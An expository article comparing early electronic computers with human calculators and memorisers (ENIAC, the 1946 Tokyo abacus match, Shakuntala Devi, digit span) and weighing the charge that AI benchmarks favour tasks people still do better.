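# Early machine superiority in arithmetic, speed and memory, and the charge that AI benchmarks test only what humans do better

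## The charge and the terms needed to judge it

Electronic computers overtook people in arithmetic, speed of calculation and exact short-term storage during the 1940s and 1950s. The machine running at Manchester in 1950 could out-calculate any living person, yet nobody ranks it above people in intelligence. Researchers now compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The skills that machines mastered first count for little in these tests. Critics say this shows bias because designers build tests out of whatever people still do better and move on to something else when machines catch up.

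The best-known early proposal for testing a machine raised a similar worry. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing described an imitation game in which an interrogator sends typed questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. One sample question asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the sample reply, given after about thirty seconds, is 105621, which is 100 too low. Whether or not Turing intended the error, an instant, correct answer would hardly have helped a machine pass for a person. He granted that the game might weight the odds too heavily against the machine, since a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. He called this objection "a very strong one" but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well regardless. That reply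 does not cover a machine that fails, which might lack intelligence or might only be unlike people.

### "Computer" as a human occupation

From the early seventeenth century until the 1940s, a computer was a person who calculated for a living. Observatories, almanac offices and armies hired these workers. Teams split long calculations into parts and worked on them simultaneously, and often a separate team repeated the work as a check. The Mathematical Tables Project, which the United States government began in 1938, employed 450 clerks to tabulate logarithms, exponentials and trigonometric functions. Because "computer" now means a machine, "human calculator" is the clearer name for such a worker, and it also covers people who do mental arithmetic as a feat.

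Digital computers were meant to do the work of human computers. Turing described the human computer as someone who follows fixed rules from a book, with "no authority to deviate from them in any detail", and who has paper and perhaps a desk calculating machine. In a digital computer, the store replaces both the paper and the book of rules, the executive unit performs single operations such as multiplying two ten-digit numbers, and the control ensures that instructions are followed in the right order. Instructions are encoded as numbers and kept in the same store as the data. In Turing's example, the instruction to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302, and to put the result back in 4302, becomes 6809430217, where the final 17 stands for the operation.

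Desk machines had already made single sums quick, but a person still had to decide what came next and enter it. Stored instructions let the machine go from one step to the next without a person. A conditional instruction (if position 4505 contains 0, go to the instruction in 6707, otherwise carry on) lets a short list of instructions run a very long calculation. Stored instructions also meant that people could change the machine's job by loading a different list. ENIAC, the general-purpose electronic computer completed at the University of Pennsylvania in 1945, at first needed a new set-up for every problem. Adele Goldstine and others later converted it to run from a set of fifty stored instructions.

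Turing concluded from this that, speed aside, one digital computer with enough storage and a suitable program can do the work of any other, so nobody needs to design a new machine for each new process. This partly resolves the puzzle about 1950. The Manchester machine was already far better than people at carrying out rules, but somebody had to supply the rules, and nobody had any for conversation. It also held only about 165,000 binary digits, while Turing estimated that a good showing in the imitation game would require about a billion.

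### Benchmarks, suites, baselines and saturation

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, define a benchmark as a combination of test data and a metric that represents one or more tasks or abilities, and that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared framework for comparing methods. In ImageNet, for example, a system sorts photographs into named categories, and its score depends on how many it gets right. A private set of long-addition problems meets the rest of the definition but becomes a benchmark only when other researchers adopt it. This requirement bears on the charge because bias could enter when a designer builds the test or later, when the field decides which tests to use.

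*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, keeps that clause in its own definition and extends the test data to include interactions with people. Neither definition requires a human score for comparison. Raji and colleagues trace benchmarking to the 1960s, when buyers compared computers only with each other, running the same program on several to decide which one to buy.

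An evaluation suite is a collection of benchmarks that its makers or users report together as a measure of overall ability. One example is GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, which combines several language tasks and which its creators presented as a step towards general-purpose language understanding. The overall measure depends on which tests a suite includes, so the charge is mostly about suites and much less about any single test.

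A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on a benchmark, under stated conditions of time and tools. If thirty accountants have an hour, a pencil and paper to do fifty ten-digit additions, their average score is a human baseline. That score would be nearly perfect if they had calculators and much lower if they had no paper. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI in chemistry and biology, therefore asks developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the test conditions, and how the human test differed from the machine's. A claim that people do better than machines on a task is incomplete without these details.

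Saturation is the point at which leading systems score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure how closely the top scores are bunched by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the statistical uncertainty of that gap, which gives a ratio R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), so it approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty. To keep very large tests from dominating, they compute the uncertainty as though a test of n items had only √n. On a test with 10,000 items, a best score of 95% and a fifth-best score of 94% give an index of about 0.91, which they class as very high saturation. If the fifth-best model scores 85%, the index is about 0.003.

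Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks. That count depends heavily on the settings they chose. When they varied them, only between 18% and 48% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands, although the ranking from least to most saturated held up well. The index also detects closely bunched scores at any level, including a low one. Akhtar and colleagues use "stagnation" for models that score alike without nearing the test's maximum score, and they concede that this is often hard to tell apart from saturation.

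The team left human performance out of that calculation because human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured, and because models that have reached the human level may still differ clearly from one another. Finding that machines have caught up with people on a test is therefore separate from finding that the test no longer distinguishes between machines, and either can be true without the other.

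### Three kinds of machine

Much confusion in this debate comes from using the word "machine" for three kinds of system. A calculator follows an exact arithmetic procedure and gets the answer right every time, within the range of numbers it can hold. The Manchester machine was a calculator when it ran a multiplication routine. A purpose-built program is designed for one task other than arithmetic, such as playing chess, which IBM's Deep Blue did well enough to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A language model is a network that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes its answer one token (a word, part of a word or a short group of digits) at a time.

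A language model runs on hardware that performs exact arithmetic at enormous speed. The hardware uses that arithmetic to compute the next token, which does not give the model an exact procedure for adding the numbers in a question. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google in *AI-rithmetic*. They drew 100 random pairs of numbers for every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked each model for only the sum. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer, and most models already got a noticeable share of the sums wrong at 20 digits.

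Most of the models' addition errors were ones a schoolchild might make. The model either misaligned the two numbers by a few places or made a carrying mistake, such as carrying a one from a column that summed to 9 or failing to carry from one that summed to 10. These two kinds of mistake account for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Unlike a calculator, GPT-5 also did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, apparently because its software splits digits into groups of three before the model receives them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually wrote a short program for the sum and did far better. Its remaining errors came from skipping the program or miscopying its output.

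*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models added numbers of up to 15 significant digits almost perfectly. They did well on multiplication and division only when they could write out long chains of reasoning, using between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens per calculation. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not check what the commercial systems did internally, so they treat the commercial systems' scores as an upper bound. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the leading models stayed above 50% on multiplication up to eight digits, but every model tested failed at fifteen.

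*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) offers an explanation based on the network's internal workings: the models combine many rules of thumb, none of which covers every case, whereas a calculator uses one procedure that does. The errors of small models fit this account. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 16,991 multiplications, none larger than three digits by four. It answered 56.4% correctly, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, its digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance.

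These results do not establish what the newest systems can do. Bolton and colleagues, writing in October 2026, note that commercial models have improved at arithmetic and often hand large calculations to a tool, though they still make mistakes. A machine-favoured skill is one in which machines clearly exceed people, and whether exact arithmetic counts as one depends on the machine. A calculator or a language model that can run code would do well on a section of fifteen-digit multiplications, but the same model might well have done badly without the tool. A suite that omits such sums therefore does not necessarily spare people a comparison they would lose.

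### The charge in two strengths

The weak form of the charge says that evaluation suites consist mostly of tasks on which people outperform machines. To test this, one takes a named suite on a named date, compares a human baseline with the best machine score on each task, and checks whether people lead on more than half. This requires some prior decisions, such as whether "people" means experts or passers-by and whether the machine may use tools. Tasks without a human baseline will remain undecided. The result can also change over time even if the suite does not. People might lead on seven out of ten tasks when a suite appears and on three out of ten a year later. Even if people do lead on most tasks, that alone would not show that anything is wrong with the suite.

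The strong form of the charge is that designers choose tasks because people do better on them, or drop tasks because people no longer do. No tally can establish designers' reasons. The most direct evidence would be a list of the tasks they considered and rejected, with their reasons, or a written rule for selecting items. Even a rule needs careful interpretation. For example, a rule that discards every question a current model answers correctly selects for questions that are hard for that model, but people may find them just as hard.

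Either form can be true without the other. Designers might pick tasks because people lead on them, only for machines to overtake people on most of them within months, which would make the strong form true and the weak form false. Or people might lead on most of a suite for reasons the designers never considered. Raji and colleagues describe the tasks in supposedly general benchmarks as "samples of convenience", assembled from whatever teams could easily get. Their position paper focuses on ImageNet and GLUE and offers no systematic count, but anyone defending the strong form still has to rule out this explanation. They would need to show that, among tasks equally easy to turn into a test, designers favour the ones on which people lead.

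Dropped tasks raise a similar difficulty, since researchers may abandon a benchmark simply because it has saturated, with the leading models' scores bunched together. If the strong form of the charge is right, researchers should lose interest in a benchmark once the best machines pass the human baseline, even if their scores remain well spread out. They should also keep a benchmark on which the leading models have bunched together below the human level. If researchers care about telling models apart, they should do the opposite in both cases. A history of benchmarks that recorded when machines passed the human baseline on each one and when it saturated could begin to separate these motives.

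Defenders of current benchmarks reply that a test should measure what machines still cannot do, because a task that every system already performs gives no information about the next one. Others make the opposite charge, that the usual tests favour machines.

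## Arithmetic and speed: machines against human calculators

Electronic machines overtook human calculators in 1945, when ENIAC ran its first programs. ENIAC could add two numbers thousands of times faster than a person. Its advantage was far smaller over a whole job, including the time to prepare the machine and feed it numbers, and a person could still finish a short enough job first.

### ENIAC and the firing tables

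The United States Army paid for ENIAC because it needed firing tables, which tell a gunner the range that each barrel angle gives for a particular gun and shell. Each table required calculating many trajectories, which was slow. Air resistance depends on the shell's speed, which changes throughout its flight, so no simple formula gives the range for an angle. Human calculators had to work out the shell's path numerically in small steps, using a desk calculator for each sum. Eckert, Mauchly and colleagues (1945), who built the machine, put the staff of the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory at about 200 human calculators in their report *Description of the ENIAC and Comments on Electronic Digital Computing Machines*. The laboratory also used differential analysers, mechanical devices that solve such equations with rotating disks, but it still expected to fall behind.

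Weik (1961), in *The ENIAC Story*, compared how long the three methods took to calculate the path of a shell that stays in the air for 60 seconds. The ratios in the last column follow from his times.

| Method | Time for one trajectory | ENIAC faster by |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled person with a desk calculator | about 20 hours | 2,400 times |
| Differential analyser | 15 minutes | 30 times |
| ENIAC | 30 seconds | |

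The time a person needed is the less certain figure. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* gives 12 hours, which lowers the speed ratio from 2,400 to 1,440. *Faster, Faster*, a chapter on ENIAC in the computer history *Reckoners*, gives only "at least several hours" for a person and about twenty minutes for the analyser. ENIAC seems to have been roughly one or two thousand times faster than a single person.

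A much larger figure circulated worldwide when the War Department unveiled ENIAC in February 1946. The N.Z. Press Association's *Mathematical Marvel* reported that the machine had solved in two hours a problem that would ordinarily take 100 trained men a year. At 2,000 working hours per man, that is a ratio of 100,000, about forty times Weik's. The dispatch does not identify the problem, so the figure cannot be checked, and the trajectory is the better guide.

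ENIAC's rates for single operations are more certain. The American Physical Society (APS) gives them as 5,000 additions or 360 multiplications of ten-digit numbers per second. The first figure follows from Eckert and colleagues' account, in which an electronic clock emitted 100,000 pulses per second and an addition took twenty of them. The automatic calculators that came just before ENIAC, which used relays and counter wheels, took between half a second and five seconds for one multiplication, compared with about three thousandths of a second on ENIAC. *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think* (Berkeley, 1949) notes that one of these machines, at Harvard, could add two 23-digit numbers in three tenths of a second. ENIAC could do 1,500 additions in that time, though of shorter numbers.

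Whole jobs never ran at these rates. Eckert and colleagues worked through the example of air flowing around a pointed shell at supersonic speed. One solution needs about 90 multiplications at each of about a thousand points. ENIAC could do that arithmetic in about five minutes, but punching the results onto 2,000 cards, at 100 cards a minute, took another twenty. They allowed half an hour in all. For a relay machine that multiplies in one second, they estimated 25 hours of computing and 8 of printing. By these estimates, ENIAC was 300 times faster at the arithmetic but only 66 times faster at the whole job.

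People also had to set up ENIAC by hand, using switches and cables. The 1945 report gives the set-up time as several hours, but Weik, writing with hindsight, described weeks of checking and set-up for a new problem. If set-up takes *S* hours, a person needs *p* hours for each trajectory and the machine needs *m*, the machine finishes a batch of *n* trajectories first only if *n* is greater than *S*/(*p* − *m*). With Weik's times and two forty-hour weeks of set-up, the machine takes about as long as a person for four trajectories and is faster for five or more. The Army wanted far more than five. Running day and night without a fault, ENIAC could have computed 2,880 trajectories a day, while all 200 of the laboratory's human calculators, working eight hours each and doing nothing else, would have managed 80.

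### Machines of the 1950s

In his preface to *Faster Than Thought* (1953), a collection of essays mostly about British machines, Bowden described their speed to the public by comparing it to speech. He wrote that they could add 500 numbers while a mathematician said "addition", and compute the sines of a dozen angles to twelve decimal places during "abracadabra". If saying "addition" takes half a second, that is 1,000 additions per second, a fifth of ENIAC's rate. Bowden was writing a lively preface, not reporting a measurement, but the estimate suggests that the new machines' largest gains were not in the speed of addition.

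The machines had become quicker to set up, since an operator could load a new list of instructions instead of moving cables, and there were more of them. Bowden counted a dozen or more working machines in the world and about 150 under construction. ENIAC went out of use in October 1955. Weik recalled that it was still running for about 100 trouble-free hours a week, but two newer machines at the same laboratory did the work more cheaply. By then human calculators had no prospect of catching up with machines on long jobs, and only short ones were still a contest.

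### The Tokyo match of 1946

Nine months after ENIAC's unveiling, an abacus operator beat the operator of an electric calculating machine in a public contest in Tokyo. *The Japanese Abacus* (Kojima, 1954) gives the result as four events to one. The abacus operator was Kiyoshi Matsuzaki, a champion from the savings bureau of the Japanese postal ministry. His opponent, Private Thomas Nathan Wood, had won a contest for the best operator of such machines in the American occupation forces. The table gives their times in seconds for each heat, with the number of correct answers out of five in brackets where Kojima reports it. Copies of his table differ by a few seconds in places.

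| Event | Matsuzaki (abacus) | Wood (electric calculator) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 50 numbers of 3 to 6 digits | 74.8, 76 | 120.2, 113 |
| Five subtractions | 60.4 (5), 60.8 (4), 60 (5) | 90 (5), 96 (4), 82 (4) |
| Five multiplications | 104.6 (4), 79 (5), 134.4 (3) | 142 (4), 80 (5), 113.6 (4) |
| Five divisions | 96.6 (5), 83.4 (4), 81 (5) | 108 (5), 79 (5), 86.6 (4) |

Matsuzaki also won a mixed event, in 81 seconds against 86.6. Kojima credits Wood with the first heat of the multiplication, although both men got four problems right and Matsuzaki was 37 seconds faster. Either one of the times is a misprint or Matsuzaki should have won that event as well. Kojima was an advocate for the abacus and got the table from Matsuzaki himself, but the newspapers also reported that the abacus won everything except multiplication.

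Wood's machine was a desk calculator, so none of this bears on whether a person could beat a computer in today's sense, although the Slide Rule Museum's *The $1 Lightning Calculator* calls it an "electric computer". Wood had to enter every number by hand, just as Matsuzaki did. Adding numbers takes little work beyond entering each digit once, so the addition event mostly tested how fast the two operators could enter them. Multiplication leaves more work after entry. Two five-digit numbers take ten keystrokes to enter but require 25 products of single digits, and two eight-digit numbers take sixteen keystrokes but require 64. The desk calculator worked those out by itself, while the abacus operator had to do them. That would explain a rule of thumb that Kojima quotes from the committee that licensed Japanese abacus operators. By this rule, a first-grade operator would win at multiplication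 when the two numbers had up to about ten digits in total, would be level at ten to twelve, and would fall further behind with each digit after that.

ENIAC could have done the fifty additions in the first event in a hundredth of a second, about 7,500 times faster than Matsuzaki, who took 75 seconds. But its card reader took in about 200 digits per second, and the fifty numbers have between 150 and 300 digits in total, so reading them would have taken about a second and cut the margin to between 50 and 100 times. A clerk would also have had to punch the cards first, which could easily have taken longer than Matsuzaki's 75 seconds.

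### Shakuntala Devi and the Univac

Shakuntala Devi, an Indian mental calculator who had performed since childhood, won the most famous victory of a person over a computer. On 24 January 1977, at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, she found the 23rd root of a 201-digit number in 50 seconds, while a Univac computer reportedly took more than a minute. The answer was 546,372,891.

Accounts disagree about the computer's model and time. Magnusson (2016), in *Shakuntala Devi*, a blog essay attempting to reconstruct the feat, cites Dallas newspaper reports from the time that named a Univac 1101 at the Bureau of Standards and gave a time of over a minute. The 1101 dates from 1951, and Magnusson guesses that it was an error for the 1110 of 1972. Hinduism Today's *Shakuntala Devi* (2000) gives a Univac 1108 and 62 seconds. Smithsonian Magazine also names the 1108 but has it finishing thirty seconds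 after Devi, which would be 80 seconds. The model and the time are both too uncertain for a difference of twelve seconds to be reliable.

How the two calculated matters more than how many seconds they took. A smaller problem that Devi solved shows how a root can be easier to find than it looks. In 1988 the psychologist Arthur Jensen handed her a card asking for the cube root of 61,629,875, and she answered 395 almost before his wife could start the stopwatch. As Magnusson points out, only a number ending in 5 has a cube ending in 5. The cube of 400 is 64,000,000, so the root is just below 400, and if it is a whole number, it has to be 395.

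The same approach works for the 23rd root but requires more calculation. Devi never disclosed her method, so the following is Magnusson's reconstruction, using techniques that other mental calculators have described.

1. The last four digits of the big number, 6771, fix the last four digits of the root. Any whole number ending in 2891 gives a 23rd power ending in 6771, and no other ending does. Someone who has memorised the right tables can read off 2891.
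2. The first digits give the size of the number. Its logarithm to base 10 is about 200.96225, which one can get from the opening figures 916748 and a memorised table of logarithms.
3. Dividing by 23 gives 8.73749, the logarithm of the root.
4. The logarithms of 5.46 and 5.47 are 0.73719 and 0.73799. The value 0.73749 lies three eighths of the way between them, which points to 5.46375, and since this kind of estimate comes out slightly high, the root begins 54637.
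5. Joining 54637 to 2891 gives 546,372,891.

The method does not use the 191 digits in the middle. The size of the problem also helped, because only roots between about 496 million and 548 million have a 23rd power with exactly 201 digits. If Devi knew the length in advance, she needed only about 53 entries from the table of logarithms in step 4. The calculation was still formidable to do in one's head. But the method works only because the answer is a whole number. If somebody had altered the last digit on the blackboard, step 1 would have produced a false ending, and the method would have given only about five correct digits.

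According to Magnusson, the Univac had the opposite task of raising the nine-digit number to the 23rd power to produce the problem. This required working out all 201 digits, but a minute is still a strangely long time. The simplest method is to multiply by the nine-digit number 22 times, splitting the growing product into groups of nine digits. This takes 1 + 2 + … + 22 = 253 multiplications of nine-digit numbers, which would have taken 0.7 seconds at ENIAC's 1945 rate. The Univac therefore probably spent most of the minute on something other than multiplying, such as reading in the program or printing. According to a Los Angeles Times profile of Devi (1988), sceptics said early on that the computer should have won. Magnusson adds that extracting the root would have been trivial for a computer programmed with the mental calculators' own tricks.

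The 50-second figure is also uncertain. The Wire describes Devi studying the number on the board and answering fifty seconds later. The Logical Indian, not a strong source, says the professor needed four minutes to write up the 201 digits. Devi could have started on the hard part, steps 2 to 4, as soon as the first six digits were up. Her working time could have been anything from 50 seconds to nearly five minutes, and there is no record of when she began. An earlier attempt by the Dutch calculator Willem (Wim) Klein fits the suspicion that conditions differed. Magnusson counts him as at least Devi's equal, but according to The Wire he took over ten minutes in 1975 to find the 23rd root of a 200-digit number.

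Neither recorded time included preparation. Hinduism Today reports that the Univac ran only after days of programming, with 13,000 instructions. Devi had spent most of her life memorising and practising. Leaving out preparation in a contest on one problem suits a prodigy well, because she can move straight to another problem of the same kind, while the programmers may have to start again.

On a large batch of work, the machine has the advantage. In Devi's other famous feat, at Imperial College London in 1980, she multiplied two 13-digit numbers in 28 seconds. If ENIAC needed five hours of set-up for such products, she could have finished about 640 of them before it began. For 10,000 products, she would have needed 78 hours of work without a break. ENIAC, slowed mainly by its card equipment, would have finished in about six hours, including set-up.

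The 28-second time is also in some doubt. Multiplying two 13-digit numbers by the usual written method takes 169 single-digit products, or six every second, before any adding up. Cosmos' *Shakuntala Devi counts her blessings* notes that the time even included delivering the 26-digit answer. The Guinness Book of World Records printed the feat with a warning that some experts refused to believe it and thought the supervision must have been defective. When Jensen tested Devi in 1988, her reaction times on simple tasks were unexceptional, so her speed with numbers did not come from a generally faster mind.

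### Why circuits find exact arithmetic easy and people find it hard

ENIAC's addition is easy to follow because the machine worked in ordinary decimal digits. It held each digit in a ring of ten electronic switches, numbered 0 to 9, with one switch marking the current digit. To add 5 to 7, the machine sent five pulses to the ring holding the 7. The first three moved the mark to 8, to 9 and round to 0, and as the mark passed 9 the ring sent a carry pulse to the ring on its left, moving that one from 0 to 1. The last two pulses moved the mark to 1 and then 2, so the two rings read 12. The same carry rule works for every pair of digits in every column, so a machine can add ten-digit numbers with ten such rings.

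The circuit is exact because only the presence or absence of a pulse matters, so a slightly weak pulse still counts as one. In an analogue device like the differential analyser, where the position of a disk stands for a quantity, a worn part gives a slightly wrong answer. Eckert and colleagues made this a main argument for digital machines. Digital machines still broke down. ENIAC had about 19,000 vacuum tubes, and Weik recalled that in its first years at the Army's proving ground the breakdowns were long and the error-free runs short. But a machine breaks down because a part fails, which engineers can replace, and it does not make more carrying errors towards the end of a long day.

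Multiplication also needs a multiplication table. ENIAC had one up to 9 × 9 built into its wiring. For each digit of the second number, it looked up the products with all the digits of the first number at once, and it collected the tens and units digits of those products separately. Here is 748 × 369 done this way.

| Digit of 369 | Products with 7, 4 and 8 | Left-hand figures | Right-hand figures |
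|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 63, 36, 72 | 6,370 | 362 |
| 6 (tens) | 42, 24, 48 | 42,400 | 2,480 |
| 3 (hundreds) | 21, 12, 24 | 212,000 | 12,400 |
| Total | | 260,770 | 15,242 |

The two totals add up to 276,012. In the first row, the 6 of 63, the 3 of 36 and the 7 of 72 each go in a separate column and make 6,370, so the machine didn't have to carry while it read the table. The rings did the carrying as each row was added. Each row took one addition time, or 0.2 milliseconds, and multiplying two ten-digit numbers took 2.6 milliseconds.

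A person who does the same sum mentally knows the table just as well, but has to remember several numbers while calculating. The first row is 748 × 9 = 6,732. The person must remember this while working out 748 × 60 = 44,880, which has its own carries, and must also remember 748, 369 and how far through 369 they have got. Adding the two rows gives 51,612, which the person must remember while working out 748 × 300 = 224,400, before adding the two. One lost digit makes the answer wrong, and the person can't tell from the total that it is wrong. Paper removes most of this burden, and so does an abacus, whose beads hold the running total. Expert abacus operators learn to work with an imaginary abacus. In 1952 Yoshio Kojima, a master operator, added ten numbers of ten digits each in 13.6 seconds without an instrument.

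That comes to about 1.4 seconds per number, nearly 7,000 times ENIAC's time for an addition. Slow nerves explain only part of this gap. Berkeley, summarising what physiologists knew in 1949, wrote that a nerve fibre can carry up to 1,000 impulses per second, so ENIAC's clock was only about a hundred times faster. This rough comparison suggests that much of the gap comes from how the brain adds. It has no ring of switches for each digit and has to use machinery that serves other purposes.

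Newman (2025), in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, argues that multiplication is an easy problem that looks hard only because people are so poorly equipped for it. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by hand takes a million single-digit products, each of them trivial. Newman estimates that a person would need weeks and would almost certainly make mistakes, whereas the processor in a cheap phone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in one second than a person could in a lifetime. The estimate of weeks is reasonable, since a million products at one per second would already take 278 hours. If Newman is right, the size of a machine's lead in arithmetic mostly reflects human weakness and is little evidence of the machine's other abilities.

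### Language models and the same sum

A language model runs on fast circuits but has some of the same difficulties with arithmetic as a person. In 748 × 369 = 276,012, the hundreds digit depends on all six digits of the question. Adding 7 × 9, 4 × 6 and 8 × 3 gives 111, and the 9 carried from the tens column makes 120, so the digit is 0. Pencil-and-paper methods start from the right, so every carry is ready when it is needed. A model that answers directly normally starts from the left. It must write 276 before it has written out any of the columns that produce the carries, so the network must somehow have accounted for all of them beforehand.

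The small model that Bolton and colleagues tested produced near misses, as one would expect if that step goes wrong. Getting the size of the answer right is the easier part, as it was for Devi, who used logarithms to find the opening digits of a root. She could supply the last digits from memorised tables, and the middle digits were the hardest.

Writing out the intermediate steps helps a model much as paper helps a person, because the model can refer back to the partial products. But it takes many tokens: Kreitner and colleagues counted thousands per calculation. Every model in *Beyond Accuracy* failed at fifteen-digit multiplication, but ENIAC could have done it in 1945 by splitting each number into two parts. That gives four multiplications of a size ENIAC could handle, which would have taken it about a hundredth of a second in total.

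A model with a tool is in the same position as Private Wood. His desk calculator presumably multiplied and divided correctly every time, but he still got at least one problem wrong in six of the ten heats for which Kojima gives a count. He probably made those mistakes when entering the numbers or writing down the answers. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, its remaining errors also arose outside the calculation.

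## Short-term memory and recall: machine storage against human span

Someone who multiplies 748 by 369 mentally has to keep several numbers in mind at once, but most people can keep only about seven digits. Psychologists call this limit the digit span, the longest list of digits a person can repeat in order after one hearing, and intelligence tests often measure it. A computer of 1948 could hold about 300 digits, far more than ordinary people can, but the best trained memorisers have since repeated longer lists than that.

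### Seven digits or four chunks

The usual figure of seven, plus or minus two, comes from George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven* (1956). Miller first supposed that short-term memory holds a fixed amount of information, measured in bits. One bit is the information in a binary digit, 0 or 1. A decimal digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so seven carry about 23. A word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so if memory held 23 bits of any material, people should remember only two or three such words.

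An experimenter named Hayes tested memory span by reading out lists at one item per second. People could repeat about nine binary digits, which carry 9 bits, or about five words, which carry 50 bits. Miller concluded that the limit applies to the number of items, however much information each one carries. He called these items chunks and admitted that he could not define a chunk very exactly.

Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, defines a chunk as a collection of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use. For example, a person who reads FBICBSIBMIRS as twelve unrelated letters will probably forget some of them, but one who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four things to remember, because the letters within each name are already linked in long-term memory.

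Cowan puts the real capacity at about four chunks, with estimates from three to five. On this view, Miller's seven is too high because people group the digits or silently repeat them while they listen. Experimenters can block the silent repetition by having people repeat a single word aloud during the list.

Not everyone accepts a fixed limit of four. Cowan lists seven opposing views, including that memories fade with time and that there is no separate short-term memory. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* summarises later experiments that partly support him. When people were prevented from silently repeating the words, they recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was one word or a well-learned pair. But when they could repeat the words to themselves and had to recall them in exact order, they did about as well on eight single words as on four pairs, as if the limit applied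 to words. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* also reports that recall tends to fall as a list gets longer, even if the number of chunks stays the same. Four is therefore a good estimate for particular laboratory conditions, but an untrained person can still recall roughly seven digits read aloud.

### The Manchester Baby against the human span

The Manchester Baby, a small experimental computer that ran its first program in June 1948, could store 1,024 binary digits (bits), divided into 32 "words" of 32 bits that the machine handled as units. Seven decimal digits, one human digit span, need about 23 bits, so the store had room for about 44 spans, or 308 digits, if a programmer treated them all as one binary number. With one ordinary number per word, it could hold nine digits in each, or 288 in all, less the space taken by the program. As long as the hardware worked,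 the Baby returned every digit unchanged, and a program could overwrite any of them. The Manchester machine that Turing described two years later held about 165,000 bits, or about 7,100 digit spans.

The figure of 44 applies only to decimal digits. The Baby's lead looks quite different with the other materials in Hayes's experiment.

| Material | Human span | Room in the Baby's store | Baby ahead by |
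|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits | 9 | 1,024 | 114 times |
| Decimal digits | 7 | 308 | 44 times |
| Words from a list of 1,000 | 5 | 102 | 20 times |

The lead shrinks because the Baby's memory is limited by the number of bits, whereas a person's is limited by the number of chunks, and no fixed number of bits per chunk would work for all three rows. The last row also overstates the machine's advantage. Ten bits are enough to pick out one word from a list of 1,000, but only if the list is already stored, and it would not have fitted into the Baby. People already have the words in long-term memory, so counting a person's five words as 50 bits leaves out the knowledge that makes each word a single item.

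People can also change how many bits they fit into a chunk. Miller describes how the psychologist Sidney Smith trained himself to hear binary digits in groups and rename each group. In groups of three, 101 000 100 111 001 110 becomes 5 0 4 7 1 6, so eighteen items turn into six. Smith could remember twelve of the renamed digits, so he could repeat 36 binary digits. With groups of four or five, he reached about 40. The Baby stored about 26 times as many binary digits as Smith could repeat, compared with 114 times the ordinary human span.

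### What trained memorisers reach

The same trick works on decimal digits but takes much more practice. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) reports on a college runner, SF, who began with an ordinary span of seven digits. Over two years and 264 sessions, he raised it to 82, still hearing the digits at one per second. A second runner, DD, learned his system and reached 68. The highest spans previously reported were around 20.

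SF turned groups of three or four digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, then close to the world record for the mile. If a group made no sense as a running time, he used an age, so 896 became a very old man, aged 89.6. He then arranged the groups into a hierarchy of larger groups, which he worked through in order when he recalled the list.

Chase and Ericsson had good evidence that their trainee's short-term memory had not grown. His span for letters stayed the same. When he had to recite the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds before recalling a list, he lost only the last few digits, so the rest must have been stored outside short-term memory. Another trainee turned digits into dates and times of day but never developed a hierarchy for storing them. She tried to keep the reminders for all her groups in short-term memory and stopped improving at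 about 18 digits, or four groups, which matches Cowan's estimate of the limit. Practice seems to have taught the two runners to use long-term memory quickly enough for a short-term task.

*An introduction to memory competitions, records and techniques* (Wiederhold, 2025) gives a record of 456 digits for the memory championship event in which a voice reads out one digit per second. That is about 1,515 bits, roughly one and a half times what the Baby could hold. Guinness World Records' *Most spoken numbers memorized at a rate of 1 per second* lists 547 digits, or about 1,817 bits, recalled by Ryu Song I of North Korea at a rival championship in 2019. The Baby could hold more digits than nearly anyone can retain after one hearing, but fewer than these two competitors did.

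Challengers for the Guinness record have 20 minutes to recall the digits, and scoring stops at the first mistake. Wiederhold observes that people fail quickly when they cannot set their own pace. In another event, competitors have an hour to memorize a printed number. The best average 0.95 digits per second, nearly the same rate as in the Guinness event, but they sustain it for more than 3,000 digits because they can slow down and go back.

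People also memorise more slowly as the list grows. Wiederhold's curve, fitted to the records, gives the rate as 47.79 × *T*^−0.36 bits per second, where *T* is the memorising time in seconds. Doubling the time therefore multiplies the total memorised by only about 1.56. By 1950, machines had already overtaken even champions in quantity. If the curve held far beyond the one-hour events it covers, a record-holder would need three or four days without a break to memorise the 165,000 bits of that year's Manchester machine.

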